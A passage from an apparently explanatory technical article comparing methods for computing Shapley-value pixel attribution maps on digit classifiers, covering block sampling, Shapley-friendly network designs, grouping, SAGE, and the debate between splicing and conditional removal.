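where *z* is a random number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this with new orderings and averages the credits.

The number of blocks determines what the average converges to. If one block contains all the pixels, the ordering has no effect and the result is Integrated Gradients. If each block contains a single pixel, the gradients within a block average to the change in output when that pixel joins, so the result is the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) named baseline Shapley in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. Intermediate numbers of blocks give a mixture. With eight blocks, seven eighths of the pixels are fully present or fully missing whenever the method takes a gradient, so the images are close to true coalitions.

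Schut and colleagues compared the resulting maps with their sampled reference maps for Fashion-MNIST, using the same measure as before, on which a perfect match scores 0 and a blank map scores 1. After 10,000 samples, the maps with eight or more blocks scored very close to 0. With one block, the score never fell below 1.1, so on this network Integrated Gradients was further from the Shapley values than a blank map. Eight blocks may not be enough for photographs, where the maps stopped changing noticeably only at 64 blocks for a ResNet-50 and at 16 for a vision transformer.

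The table gives the time for one sample on Fashion-MNIST, using the same graphics card as for the reference maps. The last column multiplies that time by 1,024, the number of samples Schut and colleagues used, with eight blocks, when they compared MMBS with other methods.

| Method | One sample | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| MMBS, 1 block | 0.0021 s | 2 s |
| MMBS, 8 blocks | 0.0138 s | 14 s |
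| MMBS, 32 blocks | 0.0954 s | 98 s |
| MMBS, 64 blocks | 0.1968 s | 202 s |
| MMBS, 128 blocks | 0.3954 s | 405 s |
| Full ordering, one pixel at a time | 0.3330 s | 341 s |

With eight blocks, a sample is 24 times as fast as a full ordering. With 128 blocks, it is no faster, because a gradient takes several times as long as an evaluation. At 14 seconds per image, one map for each of the 10,000 test images would take about 39 hours, compared with 39 days for the same number of full orderings. The gain is much larger for photographs. On the ResNet-50, a sample with eight blocks took 0.23 seconds and was about 3,000 times as fast as a full ordering.

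Full orderings can save time in two ways that narrow the gap for digits. They can reuse the same network evaluations for every class, whereas samples with blocks need new gradients for each one. For maps of all ten classes, 1,024 samples with eight blocks take up to 141 seconds, and their advantage falls from 24-fold to about 2.4-fold. Full orderings can also skip black pixels. For a digit with 150 non-black pixels, this should cut the time of a full ordering to about 0.064 seconds, less than five times that of a sample with eight blocks.

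A sample of MMBS also contains noise from the random point at which it takes each gradient. Schut and colleagues give an extreme example, a single ReLU whose input rises from −2 to 1. Its output rises from 0 to 1, but a gradient taken halfway, at −0.5, is zero and assigns no credit. MMBS scores therefore add up to the right total only on average, while scores from a full ordering always do. If the sum is far from the known total, the map needs more samples.

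For a single class on Fashion-MNIST, the evidence favours eight blocks over full orderings. But this evidence comes from one small network, and Schut and colleagues did not run the test on MNIST or include DASP.

### Networks designed for cheap Shapley values

All these methods explain an existing network. Another approach is to build the classifier so that its Shapley values are easy to compute. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) does this with modules that usually read only two to four inputs each. A module with four inputs has only 16 coalitions, so the network can compute the module's Shapley values exactly while making a prediction.

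Shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of many modules. By linearity, the Shapley values of the sum are the sums of the modules' values, so the map is exact. But the network cannot represent an interaction among more than a handful of pixels, so it classifies digits poorly. Deep ShapNet stacks layers of modules and uses the scores from one layer as the inputs to the next. It classifies much better, and its scores still add up to the right total, but they are no longer exact, for the same reason that the chain rule fails in DeepSHAP.

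Wang and his co-authors report 99.50% accuracy for Deep ShapNet on MNIST, compared with 99.17% for a convolutional network of similar size. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures are 91.95% and 91.68%. Deep ShapNet needs about four times as much computation as the convolutional network. The best classifiers at the time reached 99.84% on MNIST and 96.91% on Fashion-MNIST.

They also measured DeepSHAP's error on their networks for an eight-column table, where exact values are available. The average error was 0.31 on the deep version and 0.52 on the shallow one. Both are at least 20 times the error of KernelSHAP with its smallest sample. These networks have an unusual structure, so the result doesn't show how accurate DeepSHAP is on a convolutional network.

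*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) removes the limit on group size. Each unit in its network stands for one group of inputs and is active only if the whole group is present. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units. Each unit's weighted value is a pure interaction of its group, as in the derivation by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and is divided equally among the group's inputs. One forward pass gives the values of all the units, and a short sum of each input's shares gives its exact Shapley value.

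To compare the designs on MNIST, they selected 12 inputs per image, left the rest unchanged, and computed the exact Shapley values of those 12 by enumeration.

| Network | MNIST accuracy | Typical error of a score |
|---|---|---|
| HarsanyiNet | 99.16% | 0.0000001 |
| Shallow ShapNet | 40.18% | 0.0000004 |
| Deep ShapNet | 93.85% | 0.89 |

The figure for Deep ShapNet is the best of ten runs with the published program, but it is well below the 99.50% its designers report, so the two papers differ on how much accuracy Deep ShapNet loses. HarsanyiNet is almost as accurate as the ordinary convolutional network in the 2021 comparison, but it took about twice as long to train as an ordinary network with the same number of weights.

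Enumeration is impossible for whole images, so Chen, Lou and colleagues checked HarsanyiNet against permutation sampling. The typical difference on MNIST was 0.017 after 5,000 sampling runs and 0.012 after 10,000. Doubling the runs thus shrank the difference by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2, as expected if sampling error caused all of it.

HarsanyiNet, however, first passes the image through an ordinary convolution layer, a pooling layer and a ReLU, and its players are positions in the output rather than pixels. In the network that produced the MNIST maps, these positions form a 14 by 14 grid, so each of the 196 scores describes a small patch of the digit. Dividing a score among the patch's pixels would require a further rule.

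## Scoring groups of pixels, or a whole data set, instead of single pixels

HarsanyiNet scores 196 patches instead of 784 pixels because of how its first layers work. With an ordinary digit network, one can choose to make patches the players. All the pixels in a patch then join a coalition together and share one score.

The table shows how much this saves with square blocks and a fixed baseline. The last column gives the number of evaluations permutation sampling needs to reduce the standard error to 10% of the mean share, under the same assumptions as the earlier table of standard errors.

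| Block size | Players | Coalitions | Mean share | Evaluations for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 784 | 1.0 × 10<sup>236</sup> | 0.0013 | 62 million |
| 2 by 2 | 196 | 1.0 × 10<sup>59</sup> | 0.0051 | 3.9 million |
| 4 by 4 | 49 | 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.020 | 245,000 |
| 7 by 7 | 16 | 65,536 | 0.063 | 27,200 |

With 7 by 7 blocks, sampling is unnecessary, because evaluating all 65,536 coalitions gives exact scores and takes about half a minute at the speed Schut and colleagues measured on Fashion-MNIST. An exact calculation is sometimes feasible with 4 by 4 blocks too, because a black baseline removes every entirely black block. If the 20 by 20 box around a digit lies exactly in the middle of the image, it covers 25 blocks, and their 34 million coalitions take about four hours.

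Scoring pixels in blocks makes the map less detailed. For example, the gap at the top of a four may fall in the same block as part of a stroke, and the map then shows one score for both.

### Superpixels

A fixed grid cuts through strokes. Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so their borders tend to follow the edges in the image. A common algorithm, SLIC, clusters pixels by colour and position. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) used it to divide a photograph of a bear into 247 regions and estimated their scores from 50,000 samples. A digit's black background is all one colour, so SLIC groups the pixels there by position alone.

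DIANNA's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Binary MNIST Model using KernelSHAP*, a tutorial for a free explanation library, recommends superpixels even for images this small. It describes KernelSHAP on single pixels as inefficient and divides a handwritten zero into about 200 segments of roughly four pixels each. It uses a black baseline and draws 1,000 samples, or about five per segment. Scoring all 784 pixels separately with the same number of samples would leave only about 1.3 per pixel. The tutorial describes the resulting map as reasonable by visual inspection but does not measure its error.

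### Why a group's score can differ from the sum of its pixels' scores

Merging pixels also changes what the scores measure. In the earlier example with three pixels, where *a* needs at least one of *b* and *c*, the scores of *b* and *c* add up to 1/3. If *b* and *c* form a group, only two players remain, and the output is 1 only when both are present. Each player completes the pair in one of the two possible orderings, so each gets 1/2. Although the network is the same, the score for *b* and *c* together rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the score of *a* falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

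The difference comes from interactions, which the Shapley value divides equally among the players involved. If the players are pixels, a group's share of an interaction depends on how many of its pixels take part. If the players are groups, every group that takes part gets the same share. The pairs {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} each add 1/2 to the group's value either way. The trio's interaction of −1 subtracts 2/3 if the group's pixels count separately and 1/2 if they count as one player. The group's value is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the second.

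The two scores therefore agree if every interaction contains equally many pixels from each group that takes part in it. This is true of any interaction inside a single group and any interaction between just two pixels. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved that the scores agree for models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each group, but a convolutional network is not such a sum. With conditional removal, their result also requires the groups to be statistically independent.

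Jullum and colleagues prefer the score of the merged group. It has all of Shapley's properties in the game between groups, and it avoids computing the scores of single features. They add that there is no gold standard for forming groups and that comparing several groupings of the same input can be informative.

Neither score measures how much damage the loss of a group does. To measure this, *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) removes the group's members one by one and adds up the Shapley value that each has just before its removal. In the example, *b* is removed first, with a value of 1/6. The output then depends on having both *a* and *c*, so *c* has a value of 1/2. The group's total is 2/3, the same as for *a*, which makes sense because removing *a* reduces the output to 0, and so does removing *b* and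 *c* together. But the scores of *a* and the group now add up to 4/3, which is more than the output they are meant to explain.

### Coalitions of neighbouring pixels

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, proposed two methods that keep single pixels as players but leave out most of the coalitions. L-Shapley (L for "local") computes a pixel's exact Shapley value in a small game whose only other players are the pixels up to *k* steps away on the grid. All pixels further away stay missing. For *k* = 1, the game has five players and 32 coalitions. Neighbouring games share some of these, and the paper's formula gives 16 evaluations per pixel, or 12,544 for a digit. For *k* = 2, each game has 13 players and 8,192 coalitions.

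C-Shapley (C for "connected") uses only coalitions in which the pixels form a single connected patch. It assumes that the effects of separate patches simply add up, so that a pixel's contribution depends only on the patch it joins. A connected patch of *u* pixels has the weight

$$\frac{2}{u(u+1)(u+2)}.$$

On a line of pixels, this is the chance that the scored pixel arrives after the rest of the patch but before the two pixels just beyond the patch's ends. On a grid, a patch has more neighbours, so the exact chance differs.

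Both methods have a proven bound on their average error. The bound is small only if a pixel is almost independent of the pixels outside its neighbourhood, even when the nearby pixels are unknown. Digits do not meet this condition. For example, a dark pixel in the centre makes bright pixels on either side more likely, because the image may be a zero.

Chen, Song and colleagues tested C-Shapley on a network with two convolution layers that distinguished threes from eights with 99.7% accuracy. They replaced missing pixels with the average brightness and allowed each method 3,136 evaluations per image, four per pixel. L-Shapley needed more evaluations than this. For C-Shapley, they evaluated every square patch of up to 4 by 4 pixels (2,814 per image) and fitted a regression to the outputs.

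They then masked the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 test images and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. The log-odds fell furthest with C-Shapley, ahead of KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and the plain gradient. In an image of a 3 that the network misclassified as an 8, the highest-scoring pixels were those that could turn the 3 into an 8.

The budget of 3,136 evaluations was very small for the sampling methods. It allows permutation sampling only about four orderings, which leaves a typical error of about 14 times the mean share under the assumptions of the table above. The experiment is good evidence that C-Shapley finds influential pixels quickly, but it does not show whether the scores are close to the Shapley values, because it had no accurate reference maps to compare them with.

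### Splitting the image step by step

A hierarchy of groups removes the need to choose one block size in advance. The Owen value divides a group's score among its pixels. To compute a pixel's Owen value, we let each of the other groups join only as a whole, but let the pixels in the same group join one at a time. With the groups {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}, pixel *a* gets 1/2, and *b* and *c* get 1/4 each.

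The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software applies this idea to a hierarchy of rectangular blocks. *ShapBPT* (2026) builds the hierarchy by merging adjacent regions that look alike, so that locating an object takes fewer splits. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) starts from the edges in the image. It criticizes both fixed grids and SLIC, because a region of similar colours is not necessarily a meaningful part of an object.

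A simpler method is h-Shap, which Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, designed for large images. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants and compute their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 evaluations.
2. Discard every quadrant whose score does not exceed a threshold, such as zero.
3. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and score these parts in the same way, with the rest of the image missing.
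4. Continue down to a chosen minimum size, then divide the credit equally among the parts that are left.

h-Shap needs at most 80 evaluations, instead of 65,536, to reach blocks of 7 by 7 pixels on a digit. These are 16 for the whole image and 16 for each of the four quadrants.

The result is exact if the output is 1 whenever at least one important part is present and 0 otherwise. A detector of infected cells in a blood smear comes close to this, since one infected cell is enough for a positive result. If there are *k* important parts, whichever is added first raises the output to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/*k*. A quadrant with no important part scores zero and can be discarded without loss.

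A digit classifier, by contrast, usually needs several strokes together to recognise an eight. This can cause h-Shap to assign credit wrongly, as in the three-pixel example. If it first scores *a* against the group {*b*, *c*}, each gets 1/2. It then splits the group and scores *b* and *c* with *a* missing. The output stays at 0, so h-Shap discards both pixels and gives *a* all the credit.

Teneggi and colleagues saw a similar failure on blood smears, where patches of 5 by 5 pixels were too small for the network to recognise a cell. With larger patches, h-Shap was 10 to 100 times as fast as other Shapley methods on smears, traffic scenes and artificial images of shapes, and it located the relevant objects more accurately. They did not test h-Shap on digits.

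### SAGE: one map for a whole data set

SAGE, the global method that Covert and colleagues introduced together with their stopping rule, uses the reduction in the network's average loss as its value function,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr],$$

where *X* is a random image, *Y* its correct class, and *f*<sub>*S*</sub> the average output when only the pixels in *S* are present. For digits, the loss ℓ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3. If the full images bring this down to 0.1, there is a reduction of 2.2 to share out, or about 0.003 per position. A negative score means that a position makes the predictions worse on average.

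If the local Shapley values explain the loss instead of a class probability, then by linearity the SAGE score of a position is the average of its local values over all the images. One could therefore compute a local map for each image and average the maps, but SAGE samples the average directly. It draws a random image, adds the pixels in a random order, credits each pixel with the drop in loss, and then repeats this with another image.

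To see why this is cheaper, let ω<sup>2</sup> be the variance of a pixel's local score between images and σ<sup>2</sup> the average variance of its credit between orderings of the same image. With *K* images and *M* orderings for each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{KM}.$$

Sampling more orderings for the same image reduces only the second term, whereas adding a new image reduces both. For a fixed total *KM*, the error is therefore smallest with one ordering per image. If σ<sup>2</sup> is nine times ω<sup>2</sup>, for example, averaging a thousand local maps with 10,000 orderings each takes 10 million orderings, while SAGE reaches practically the same precision with 10,000.

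Covert and colleagues found that averaging local maps took 100 to 10,000 times as many evaluations as estimating scores for the whole data set directly, a factor roughly equal to the number of images. They ran each local map until it fully converged, and they note that a looser criterion would have narrowed the gap but made the individual maps useless.

Even so, a SAGE ordering needs far more evaluations than an ordering for a local map. A local map with splicing needs only one background image per ordering, but SAGE needs many for every coalition because it has to average the outputs before taking the logarithm. With 128 background images, the number its designers used for MNIST, one ordering takes about 100,000 evaluations.

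### The MNIST experiments with SAGE

The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 256 units and no convolution. Covert and colleagues trained it on 54,000 images, kept 6,000 to decide when to stop training, and computed the scores on the 10,000 test images. They compared SAGE with four simpler ways to score a position:

- A permutation test shuffles the pixel's values among the images and records the rise in loss.
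- Mean replacement sets the pixel to its average brightness in every image and records the rise in loss.
- Ablation retrains the network without the pixel.
- A single-pixel predictor is a model trained on that pixel alone, and its performance is the score.

Most of the maps had high scores in the central region. SAGE and the single-pixel predictors produced the most plausible maps. The permutation test and mean replacement produced noisy maps with negative scores for many central pixels, which would mean the network did better without those pixels. The ablation map was meaningless, because retraining without one pixel makes almost no difference when its neighbours carry nearly the same information.

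The researchers next tested whether the total score of a set of pixels predicts well how useful the set is. They drew 1,500 random sets, trained a new network on each, and compared its performance with the set's total score.

| Method | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.4868 |
| Single-pixel predictors | 0.4865 |
| Permutation test | 0.4855 |
| Mean replacement | 0.4824 |
| Ablation | −0.4536 |

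SAGE ranked first, but the differences among the top four are too small to matter. Its correlations on the four tabular datasets were between 0.86 and 0.99. The correlation for MNIST was lower, probably because pixels carry overlapping information. A set's total score keeps growing as pixels are added, but performance levels off once the network has enough of them to recognise the digit.

The methods differed more clearly when new networks were trained on only the selected pixels. With the highest-scoring pixels, SAGE's selection gave the best accuracy. With the lowest-scoring pixels, a good method should lead to poor accuracy. The single-pixel predictors did best on this second test and SAGE also did well, but most of the other methods failed to find pixels without predictive power. Because both tests train new networks, they measure how much information the selected pixels contain, which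 may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

### Speeding up SAGE

SAGE is still used, for example in mlr-org's R package *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations* (2026). The original free software includes an MNIST example of how to speed up the calculation for data with many features. Its developers recommend removing features in groups, which leaves fewer coalitions to sample.

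They also offer several estimators and suggest starting with permutation sampling. A regression like KernelSHAP's may converge a little faster, but it spreads the uncertainty more evenly across features, whereas permutation sampling leaves the important ones most uncertain. Scoring one feature at a time lets low-variance features converge sooner but can give wider confidence intervals. Another estimator estimates only the sign of each feature's score, for cases where it is enough to know whether the feature helps or hurts.

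Using one default value per missing pixel instead of 128 background images saves even more computation on MNIST, because each coalition then takes a single evaluation. Combined with 4 by 4 blocks, this reduces an ordering from about 100,000 evaluations to 49. But the developers call default values a fast, low-quality approximation. They think a surrogate network could be better than either default values or splicing, though it requires training a second model.

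## What replaces a missing pixel, and surrogate networks

Default values, splicing and surrogate networks differ in more than speed, because each defines its own value function.

Suppose a classifier separates threes from eights, and its output for "three" is *s*(1 − *g*). Here *s* is the brightness of a pixel on the right-hand curve, which is white (1) in both digits, and *g* is the brightness of a pixel on the left, where an eight has ink and a three has a gap. In an image of a three, *s* = 1 and *g* = 0, so the output is 1. The table gives the exact Shapley values under four rules. For splicing, the data are half threes and half eights.

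| Missing pixels become | Output with both missing | Curve pixel | Gap pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Those of a random image (splicing) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

### The black baseline and blank pixels

The gap pixel scores zero against a black baseline, although inking it would turn the output from 1 to 0. In every network, a pixel that matches the baseline is a null player, so it scores exactly zero for all ten classes.

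This leaves only the inked pixels as players, which saves evaluations, but blank space can then never get credit, however much the network relies on it. The scores must still add up to the same total, so the credit goes to the ink instead. In the table, the curve pixel receives all of it, even though its brightness is the same in threes and eights and can't be used to distinguish them. The network may therefore be using the gap even when the gap's score on such a map is zero.

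A baseline of any single colour gives zero to the pixels that already have that colour. A white baseline, for example, gives zero to every fully white pixel, which on a digit means the core of the stroke. If the baseline is the average training image, only pixels that match the average score zero, mainly those on the outer rim of the image.

A baseline also produces images unlike any in the network's training data. Blackening a random half of the pixels turns a pen stroke into a line of specks. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the problem with photographs: if a classifier tends to return "dog" for any image with many random black pixels, the map for a picture of a dog will partly reflect the classifier's response to those black pixels.

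### Splicing

Splicing avoids the choice of a colour by taking the missing pixels from other images in the data. Its value function is the average output over these composites,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where *x*<sub>*S*</sub> stands for the pixels present in the explained image and *x*′<sub>*S̄*</sub> for the remaining pixels of a randomly drawn image *x*′. Blank pixels can now receive credit, because the replacement is sometimes white.

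However, the composites are no more realistic than the specks. If a coalition contains half the pixels of a three and the other image is a zero, the composite mixes scattered fragments of both digits. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows five such composites of one MNIST digit, and none resembles handwriting.

They also tested how much this matters on artificial data, where they knew the right explanation. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the points, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to find the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. With splicing, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and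 two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal failed far less often.

The errors arise because splicing creates new outliers. When a point with the hidden value 0 receives features from a point with the value 1, its features become inconsistent with each other, and the detector responds to that inconsistency. An image spliced from two digits is an outlier in the same sense.

On MNIST, the damage from splicing depends on the size of the coalition. Frye and colleagues plotted the average marginal contribution at each size and found that, with splicing, nearly all of the contribution came from very large coalitions, where few pixels are spliced in. The map therefore mainly reflects how the network treats nearly complete digits.

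### Conditional removal

Conditional removal averages only over images that agree with the visible pixels:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x')\;\big|\;x'_S=x_S\bigr].$$

If the visible pixels show the right-hand side of a three, the average covers the threes and eights, and perhaps a few nines, that share exactly that side, and includes no fragments of zeros.

The simplest way to calculate this is to search the data set for matching images and average their outputs. Yeh and colleagues explain that this method gives every feature the same score if none of the explained example's feature values occur elsewhere in the data. Any coalition with at least one feature then matches only the example itself, so *v*(*S*) jumps to the full output when the first feature is added, and each feature is added first equally often. On a digit, a total of 0.9 would be split into 784 scores of about 0.0011, whatever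 the network does. Many pixels of a real digit are black and match thousands of images, but a few grey pixels at the edge of a stroke are usually enough to single out one image.

Estimating the average therefore requires a model that generalises from similar images. Frye and colleagues proposed two ways to learn one.

**Filling in the pixels.** A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. For MNIST, the code had 16 numbers. Frye and colleagues added a masked encoder, which receives only the visible pixels and has to produce nearly the same distribution of codes as the ordinary encoder does from the whole image. Training maximises

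$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-D\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|x_S)\bigr)-\beta\,D\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr),$$

where *z* is the code, *q* the encoder, *r* the masked encoder and *p*(*x*|*z*) the decoder. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards agreement between the encoders, and the third keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution *p*(*z*).

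To estimate *v*(*S*), one draws several codes from the masked encoder, decodes each into a complete image, runs the classifier on them and averages the outputs. Yeh and colleagues object that the decoded images need not reproduce the visible pixels, so the average may include images that don't meet the condition.

**Predicting the average directly.** The other method skips the images. A surrogate network *g* receives the masked image and returns an estimate of the classifier's average output, so each coalition takes one evaluation. Unlike a proxy model, a surrogate serves the whole data set. Its training works as follows:

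1. Draw a training image and record the classifier's ten probabilities for it.
2. Draw a coalition with the weights of Shapley's formula, which means first drawing a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then that many pixels at random.
3. Set every missing pixel to −1, a brightness that no real pixel has, so that the surrogate can distinguish "missing" from "black".
4. Run the surrogate on the masked image and compute the squared difference between its ten outputs and the classifier's.
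5. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce that difference, and repeat with new images and new coalitions.

The classifier runs only on complete, real images, and the surrogate never receives a correct value of *v*(*S*) as its target. It nevertheless learns to estimate *v*(*S*) because of a basic property of squared error. Among all the images that share the visible pixels *x*<sub>*S*</sub>, the masked input is the same, so the surrogate has to give a single answer *c*. Its expected loss is

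$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-c)^2\,\big|\,x_S\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(x)\,\big|\,x_S\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,|\,x_S]-c\bigr)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on *c*, and the other term is zero only when *c* is the conditional average. Suppose the visible pixels fit three equally likely images, with outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their mean, 0.6, gives the lowest average squared error, 0.127. The median, 0.8, would give 0.167.

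### The MNIST experiment

Frye and colleagues tried all this on a classifier that was 98% accurate on digits whose pixels were either black or white. The classifier had a single hidden layer of 512 units and no convolution. The surrogate had two hidden layers of 512 units and trained for 2,000 passes over the data. If each image got a fresh mask on every pass, the surrogate would have been trained on about 2,000 of the 10<sup>236</sup> coalitions of each training digit.

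They scored each method by the squared difference between its estimate of *v*(*S*) and the classifier's output on the full image, averaged over test images, coalitions and classes.

| Estimate of the missing pixels' effect | MNIST | Drug survey, 10 yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 0.0448 | 0.0634 |
| Autoencoder with masked encoder | 0.0257 | 0.0536 |
| Surrogate network | 0.0121 | 0.0441 |
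| Exact conditional average | unknown | 0.0436 |

No method can reach zero, because the visible pixels do not fully determine the output. The best possible score is not known for MNIST, but it is for the drug survey, where each combination of answers is common enough to calculate the exact average by counting. On that survey, the surrogate came within 0.0005 of the best possible score.

The scores still put limits on the errors. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package for conditional removal, splits the score into the method's mean squared error as an estimate of the true conditional average and an unavoidable part that is the same for every method. Neither part can be negative, so the unavoidable part on MNIST is at most 0.0121, the surrogate's whole score. Splicing therefore has a mean squared error of at least 0.0448 − 0.0121 = 0.0327, or a typical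 error of about 0.2 in each class probability. The typical error is between 0.12 and 0.16 for the autoencoder and at most 0.11 for the surrogate.

This comparison assumes that the conditional average is the right answer, which an advocate of splicing would not accept. A low score also doesn't guarantee a good map. Jullum and colleagues point out that errors in *v*(*S*) can cancel when Shapley's formula combines the coalitions. In a simulation study they cite, however, methods with lower scores tended to have more accurate Shapley values.

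Across their experiments, Frye and colleagues needed about a tenth as many evaluations with the surrogate as with the autoencoder to reach the same standard error, because the autoencoder fills in images randomly, which adds noise. The surrogate's score also varied less over ten training runs on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, compared with 0.0005 for the autoencoder.

The maps show randomly drawn test digits and use 16,000 samples per pixel, which left an average uncertainty of 0.2% of the highest score in each image. With the surrogate, the strokes stand out clearly, and so do some blank regions beside them. The maps from splicing are paler, with the credit spread over the whole area of the digit. Both kinds of map have the same total, since both rules return the average output over the data when every pixel is missing. With the surrogate, the contributions also came from much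 smaller coalitions than with splicing. A few visible pixels are often enough to narrow down which digit it is, as long as the rest of the image stays plausible.

Clearer maps are not necessarily more faithful to the network. Conditional removal is bound to highlight pixels that reveal the digit, so it highlights strokes for any classifier that works. The experiment also doesn't show how well a surrogate works for a convolutional network or for digits with grey levels, where what it learns has to cover far more distinct images.

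### The dispute over conditional removal

The objection to conditional removal is that it can give credit to pixels that the network does not use. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels in the gap, *g* and *h*, always have the same brightness, and that the output for "three" is 1 − *g*, so the network ignores *h*. If the data are half threes and half eights, splicing gives 1/2 to *g* and nothing to *h* for an image of a three. Under conditional removal, either pixel alone is enough to identify the digit, so whichever is added first raises the output from 1/2 to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each pixel scores 1/4.

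Correlated pixels share credit in this way even when the network uses only one of them. If 25 pixels in the gap always had the same value, each would score 0.02. Neighbouring pixels of a digit are strongly correlated, so this affects most of the map.

Researchers disagree on whether giving credit to features without any direct effect is a fault. Yeh and colleagues report that Adler and co-workers counted it as an advantage, while Merrick and Taly, and Sundararajan and Najmi, counted it as a defect. In 2020, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum framed the question as causal. Splicing corresponds to an intervention, in which an experimenter changes a pixel and leaves the others alone, while conditional removal corresponds to an observation, in which learning one pixel's value changes what one expects of the rest.

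Supporters of conditional removal reply that intervening on a pixel doesn't show how the classifier works on real digits. Frye and colleagues call splicing an uncontrolled technique, because a neural network's behaviour on inputs far from its training data can be arbitrary. They add that splicing can produce different maps for two networks with identical outputs on all real images. A network that computes 1 − *h* instead of 1 − *g* classifies every digit in the example the same way, but splicing moves all the credit from one pixel to the other. Conditional removal gives 1/4 to each pixel for both networks, because it uses only their outputs on real images.

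This difference makes splicing open to abuse. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict incomes from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for any change in output when a person's recorded sex changes. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. With splicing, the score for sex fell to zero in the retrained network, although it could still get much of the same information from other columns. Conditional removal gave both networks similar explanations.

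Covert and colleagues argue in *Explaining by Removing* that conditional removal is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In their view, the output for a partly hidden image should be the same kind of quantity as a prediction from partial information.

But the better the classifier, the less conditional removal reveals about the classifier itself. If the output equals the true probability of each class given the image, then *v*(*S*) equals the true probability given the visible pixels, and the map describes only the data. Frye and colleagues confirmed this on the drug survey by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 coalitions of 10 features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched the average score that conditional removal gave that feature on the original, fixed model.

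"True to the Model or True to the Data?", a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, recommends choosing between the two kinds of explanation by application, according to Yeh and colleagues. A high score for a pixel the network ignores is a serious drawback for someone debugging a digit network, who needs to know which pixels it reads, but harmless for someone who wants to know which parts of a digit indicate its class. Computing both maps can help. A pixel with a high score under conditional removal and almost none under splicing may carry information that the network takes from other pixels, although odd behaviour on spliced images can produce the same pattern.

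### A proposal between the two

Yeh and colleagues dispute the claim that conditional removal is safe from manipulation. When the visible pixels form an unusual combination, conditional removal averages the network's output over only rare images, and someone can change the output on those images without noticeably affecting the network's accuracy. In their census experiment, they retrained a biased network so that its outputs changed mainly on unrealistic inputs. The retraining pushed the score for sex below zero with baselines and splicing, and reduced it by more than half with two versions of conditional removal.

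For the version with a surrogate, they retrained the surrogate. Its error on held-out data hardly changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277, but the explanation changed greatly. A low error, the same measure as in the MNIST table, therefore does not guarantee that the map is reliable.

Their proposal, the Joint Baseline value function, multiplies the network's output by the probability density *p* of the composite image:

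$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}),$$

where *x*′ is now a fixed baseline. A composite that looks like no real image has a density close to zero, so the network's output on it hardly counts. Yeh and colleagues prove that only this function satisfies a list of axioms that take both the network and the data into account. One of the axioms limits how much *v*(*S*) can change when the output changes only where the density is low. In the census experiment, the score for sex fell only slightly.

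They estimate the density by training a second classifier to separate real data from artificial composites. If this classifier gives an image a probability *q* of being real, the image's estimated density is proportional to *q*/(1 − *q*). On photographs from 50 classes, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate.

The proposal also has drawbacks. The scores now add up to a difference in the product of class probability and density, rather than in class probability alone, so a pixel can get a positive score merely because it makes the image look more typical. A pixel that already equals the baseline still scores exactly zero, because replacing it leaves the composite unchanged, and with it both *f* and *p*. With a black baseline, the gap in the three would again score zero.

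### Where a surrogate goes wrong

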